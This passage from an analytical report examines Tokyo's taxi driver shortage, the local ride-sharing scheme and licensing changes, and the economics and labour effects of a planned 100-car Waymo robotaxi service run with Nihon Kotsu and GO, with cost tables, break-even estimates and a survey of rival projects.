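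MLIT's slides on Tokyo's latest fare rise, *東京のタクシー運賃改定について* (2026), put the national average age of taxi drivers at 63.3, while the federation quotes 56.8 from a government wage survey. The survey probably misses many older drivers at very small firms. Tokyo's drivers are younger than the national average by either figure.

### When passengers cannot get a taxi

Tokyo's company taxis had a passenger for 47.8% of the distance they drove in fiscal 2025, only slightly more than the 46.7% in fiscal 2019, before the pandemic. If the city were short of taxis all day, that share should have risen more.

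MLIT's slides show that the share of app requests matched with a car rose in about 90% of time slots between 2023 and 2025, but they do not give the rates themselves. Published waiting times would be more useful to passengers, since a request that gets a car after 20 minutes still counts as a match.

Central Tokyo is short of taxis mainly on weekday mornings. In February 2026, MLIT's Tokyo office estimated from app data that the area needed 870 more cars (2.5% of the fleet) between 7 and 11 am from Monday to Friday, and it listed no shortage at other times. The first such estimate, in March 2024, was 1,780 cars for the same hours.

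Tourism has added to demand for taxis, but trips remain below their pre-pandemic level. Japan had 35.5 million foreign visitors in the first ten months of 2025, more than the 31.9 million in all of 2019. Yet Tokyo's company taxis made 31 million fewer trips in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2019. Higher fares, changed habits and idle taxis may each explain part of the drop. On an average day, 30% of company taxis stay in the garage, up from about 26% before the pandemic. Some are there for repairs, but the increase is most likely due to a lack of drivers.

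People who hail taxis in the street may also see a shortage that app users don't. FRIDAY DIGITAL's *Why Taxis Ignore Raised Hands* describes companies introducing taxis that take only app bookings, partly because young drivers dislike searching for passengers at the roadside. An empty taxi that drives past a raised hand may be on its way to a passenger who has already called or booked. About a third of taxi trips in fiscal 2025 began with such a pickup, and the number of these pickups rose by 16% in a year.

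### Ride-sharing through taxi companies

Japan first responded by letting people drive passengers in their own cars, but only under a taxi company. The scheme began in Tokyo on 8 April 2024. According to *東京のタクシー2025* (2025), the previous edition of the yearbook, the taxi company employs the drivers, who need only an ordinary licence, and is responsible for operations and vehicle maintenance. Unlike Uber drivers in America, who choose when to work, drivers in the Japanese scheme can work only in the hours and areas where officials recognise a taxi shortage, with some extra allowance for rain, extreme heat and large events.

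By April 2026 the scheme covered 149 areas, 1,009 companies and 10,964 cars, according to the taxi federation. The federation does not say how many trips the cars made. The number of cars is a poor measure of trips, because a car used for two hours on a Friday counts the same as one used every morning.

Tokyo's quotas are much larger than the official shortage, because the taxi association can ask for more. In April 2026 MLIT's Tokyo office listed these:

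| Time | Shortage in app data | Quota including the association's request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday to Friday, 7 to 11 am | 870 | 2,080 |
| Friday and Saturday, 4 to 8 pm | None listed | 550 |
| Saturday, midnight to 5 am | None listed | 1,020 |

The same association says in its annual report that the shortage is steadily easing. The two positions are compatible if the association wants spare capacity for bad days. A large quota also helps taxi companies argue that Japan does not need a looser ride-sharing law, which they strongly oppose.

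### Easier licences and foreign drivers

The government has also made it quicker to become a taxi driver. *おかげさまで114年目 タクシーは「進化」し続けます！* (2026), a set of slides by the Tokyo taxi association 東京ハイヤー・タクシー協会, lists the changes. People who take a special course can now qualify at 19 with one year's driving experience, instead of at 21 with three. About 80% of applicants pass the new test, which covers safety and passenger service, compared with about half for the old one, which included geography. In September 2025 the minimum training for the licence fell from 40 hours over six days to 29 hours over three.

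Companies also asked drivers to change shifts. Many Tokyo taxis used to concentrate on late-night passengers, but since January 2024 the association has asked its members to keep more cars on the road between 7 and 10 am.

Tokyo gained 5,664 registered company drivers between March 2023 and March 2026, but it is hard to say which measure caused the increase. MLIT points to the fare rise of November 2022, which increased what drivers could earn. The fare rise fits the timing better than the shorter training, which came near the end of the period.

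Foreign recruitment started later, when Japan opened its specified skilled worker visa to taxi drivers in 2024. The federation wants companies to use the visa actively, but recruits still need a Japanese licence for carrying passengers and enough Japanese to deal with them, so this route takes time. The federation's recovery figure does not separate foreign drivers from others.

Pay may limit how many new drivers taxi companies can recruit. Taxi drivers across Japan earned an estimated ¥4.5 million in 2025, compared with ¥5.5 million in manufacturing. Drivers in their early twenties and those over 65 earned more than factory workers of the same age, but a 45-year-old factory worker would usually earn less by switching to taxi driving.

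### What 100 robotaxis would add

A hundred robotaxis would equal 0.28% of central Tokyo's taxis, or 0.37% of its company taxis. If each worked every day and made 25 trips a day, about the same as an ordinary company taxi in use, they would provide around 910,000 trips a year. That is 0.6% of the trips company taxis provided in fiscal 2025.

They would help more with the morning shortage. If all 100 were working at 8 am on a weekday, they could fill 11% of the 870-car gap. But the streets are also busiest then, and Waymo may prefer to start with quieter hours.

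Staffing 100 taxis takes about 200 drivers. Tokyo's taxi companies added 2,209 registered drivers in the year to March 2026, so ordinary recruitment adds 200 in under six weeks. The first fleet would test the technology and the business but have very little effect on the supply of taxis.

### Where the fare goes

MLIT checks taxi companies' accounts before it raises fares. For Tokyo's April 2026 fare increase, its Kanto bureau (2026) published the combined costs of 30 companies, and the ministry's slides put their combined fleet at 2,797 cars. Dividing the costs by the number of cars gives the average cost per taxi in fiscal 2024.

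| Cost | Per car, per year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers | ¥11.10 million | 69.1% |
| Other staff | ¥0.61 million | 3.8% |
| Fuel | ¥0.53 million | 3.3% |
| Repairs | ¥0.19 million | 1.2% |
| Depreciation of vehicles | ¥0.23 million | 1.5% |
| Other operating costs | ¥1.48 million | 9.2% |
| Administration | ¥1.35 million | 8.4% |
| Interest and similar costs | ¥0.08 million | 0.5% |
| Allowed profit | ¥0.49 million | 3.1% |

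More than two-thirds of the cost of running a taxi goes to drivers. The car accounts for so little of this cost that a robotaxi could have several times the depreciation and repair bills of an ordinary taxi and still be cheaper to run, provided it really saves the labour.

The new fares are ¥500 for the first kilometre and ¥100 for every further 232 metres. The four-kilometre ride from Ginza to Toyosu now costs ¥1,800 when traffic is moving, ¥100 more than at the 2022 rates. Average fares rose by 10.14%, with about seven percentage points of the increase meant for drivers' pay and working conditions. A robotaxi operator that charges ordinary fares will also collect the part meant for drivers, although it has no drivers to pay.

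### What a robotaxi could cost and still break even

The 30 companies took ¥15.3 million in fares per car in fiscal 2024. The 2026 fare rise would increase this to ¥16.8 million, assuming no loss of passengers. If overheads stay at ¥3.5 million per car, a robotaxi would at least break even if its other costs were no more than ¥13.3 million a year, or about ¥36,000 a day. Those costs include the car, electricity, maintenance, supervision and whatever Waymo charges.

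The partners have published none of these costs, so the next table is an illustration. Only the first two rows start from published accounts.

| Item | Per car, per year | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fares | ¥16.8 million | The same amount of work as an ordinary taxi, at 2026 fares |
| Overheads | −¥3.5 million | Other staff, other operating costs, administration and interest stay the same |
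| Car and Waymo's hardware | −¥2.0 million | ¥10 million in total, spread over five years |
| Electricity | −¥0.4 million | 62,000 km, 200 watt-hours per km, ¥30 per kilowatt-hour |
| Repairs, cleaning and calibration | −¥1.5 million | About eight times an ordinary taxi's repair bill |
| On-site responders | −¥1.5 million | Five on duty day and night for 100 cars |
| Left for supervisors and Waymo | ¥7.9 million | |

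Supervision decides the result. Keeping one supervisor on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If each employee works 1,800 hours and costs ¥6 million, that single post costs ¥29.2 million. (The responders' cost uses the same figures.)

| Cars per supervisor | Supervision per car | Left for Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | ¥9.7 million | −¥1.8 million |
| 4 | ¥7.3 million | ¥0.6 million |
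| 10 | ¥2.9 million | ¥5.0 million |
| 20 | ¥1.5 million | ¥6.4 million |
| 40 | ¥0.7 million | ¥7.2 million |

With three cars per supervisor, as at Eiheiji, the service would lose money even if Waymo received nothing. With ten, it could cover its running costs fairly comfortably. Going from 20 to 40 would save much less, so a permit that allowed 20 cars per supervisor would give the companies most of the saving.

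Ordinary taxis were in use on just under 70% of days. A robotaxi in use on 90% of days would take roughly ¥5 million more in fares, if there were enough passengers. But a robotaxi that can't take trips outside its permitted streets and waits behind delivery vans could easily earn 20% less than a taxi with a driver, a difference of ¥3.4 million.

A fleet of 100 cars would not be a good business for Waymo even in the favorable cases. At ten cars per supervisor, its share would be ¥500 million a year, or about $3.3 million at ¥150 to the dollar. That would pay for a small team of engineers but cover very little of the cost of adapting the system to Japan. Waymo needs either a much larger fleet in Tokyo or other Japanese cities where it can reuse the work.

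### What companies, unions, officials and riders want

Taxi companies oppose American-style ride-sharing but want to take part in robotaxi services. At its convention in October 2025, the taxi federation urged taxi companies to take an active role in driverless taxis, which it described as the future of mobility. In a separate resolution, it promised to do everything it could to stop a new ride-sharing law. It objected that ride-sharing companies avoid final legal responsibility for the service and treat drivers as independent contractors. Neither objection applies to a robotaxi that runs under a taxi company's licence.

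The federation's chairman is Ichiro Kawanabe of GO and Nihon Kotsu, so the industry's main representative on robotaxis has a direct interest in this service, though its position may still be sincere. A company with 20 cars may see robotaxis differently, because it has too few vehicles to spread the cost of a monitoring room and would have to compete with robotaxis or join a larger group.

The federation names labour unions among its allies against ride-sharing, but it mentions no such alliance in its call for robotaxis. Ride-sharing threatens both employers and drivers, whereas driverless taxis could raise employers' profits while reducing the need for drivers. Unions would have good reason to ask for retraining and a guarantee against dismissals before the fleet grows.

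Officials want both more drivers and more automation. MLIT raised fares partly to improve drivers' pay, and is also working towards the cabinet's target of 10,000 automated service vehicles. These aims could conflict in Tokyo, though they hardly do in a village where the last taxi driver is about to retire. An expert panel under the Consumer Commission reviewed the fare rise and may check after about two years whether companies have improved working conditions, by which time robotaxis could be charging the same fares.

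There is less evidence about riders. The Tokyo association surveys them every year, and in summer 2025 it did so in taxis, at major taxi ranks and online. About three-quarters of respondents considered fares reasonable for a door-to-door service. But the survey took place before the latest fare rise, and people already in a taxi are less likely than others to find taxis too expensive or hard to get. The published questions cover fares, payment, shortages and habits, but not driverless cars.

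### Whether robotaxis would replace drivers

The partners say robotaxis will complement human drivers, which is plausible for the first 100 cars. On an average day in fiscal 2025, about 7,700 company taxis in central Tokyo were not in use, and replacing one of them with a robotaxi puts nobody out of work. Many drivers are also near retirement, so a company could shrink its workforce for years without dismissing anyone.

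The claim is much less convincing for a large fleet once costs are considered. Only savings on drivers are large enough to pay for the technology, so the business works only if each robotaxi does the work of about two drivers with a small fraction of their labour. A fleet of 5,000 would therefore do the work of around 10,000 people, or nearly a fifth of Tokyo's working company drivers. New jobs in depots and monitoring rooms would offset some of the lost driving work. With one supervisor on duty for every ten cars, the fleet would need about 2,400 supervisors, plus responders and cleaners, but the companies would have a strong incentive to reduce those numbers.

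Drivers could lose income well before they lose jobs, because their pay generally depends on the fares they take. If robotaxis handled many of the short, frequent trips in the centre, drivers would spend more time without passengers or travel farther to find them. Some drivers could earn more, however, because robotaxis confined to a few wards would leave them the airport runs and trips to the suburbs, which pay well.

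Nihon Kotsu could make its claim easier to check by publishing how many drivers it employs each year, how much they earn, and whether each robotaxi replaces a taxi in use or an idle one.

### Other robotaxi projects

Honda's plan came closest to a rival service in Tokyo. The company intended to launch driverless taxis there in 2026 with Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, but its American partner pulled out in 2024. That left Honda without a firm plan, according to a January 2026 Malay Mail article based on reporting by The Japan Times. Nihon Kotsu and GO now depend on Waymo for the system that drives the car, just as Honda depended on a single foreign partner.

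Nissan has been testing in Yokohama and aiming to start a service in fiscal 2027. Monet Technologies, which SoftBank and Toyota founded, has been testing in Tokyo's Toyosu area, so Toyota has a connection to a Tokyo project besides Waymo's. In January, Malay Mail described the Nissan and Monet projects as small pilots.

Tier IV, whose vehicles run in Shiojiri, is working on robotaxis with Newmo, a young company that runs taxis in Osaka. Newmo provides the taxi licences and Tier IV provides Japanese software, the same division of labour as between Nihon Kotsu and Waymo.

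Uber already sends passengers to Japanese taxi companies through its app, and the British company Wayve is supplying driving software for Nissan's ordinary cars. Together, Uber, Wayve and Nissan have most of what a robotaxi service needs. Tesla began testing its supervised driving system on Japanese roads in 2025, but the system is Level 2 technology for private owners.

None of these companies had a permit for driverless taxis in central Tokyo in May 2026. Waymo has a large lead in driverless experience, but all of it comes from abroad. A rival trying to catch up in Tokyo would also need a taxi company as a partner. The area has more than 300, so Waymo's partnership with Nihon Kotsu still leaves many to choose from.
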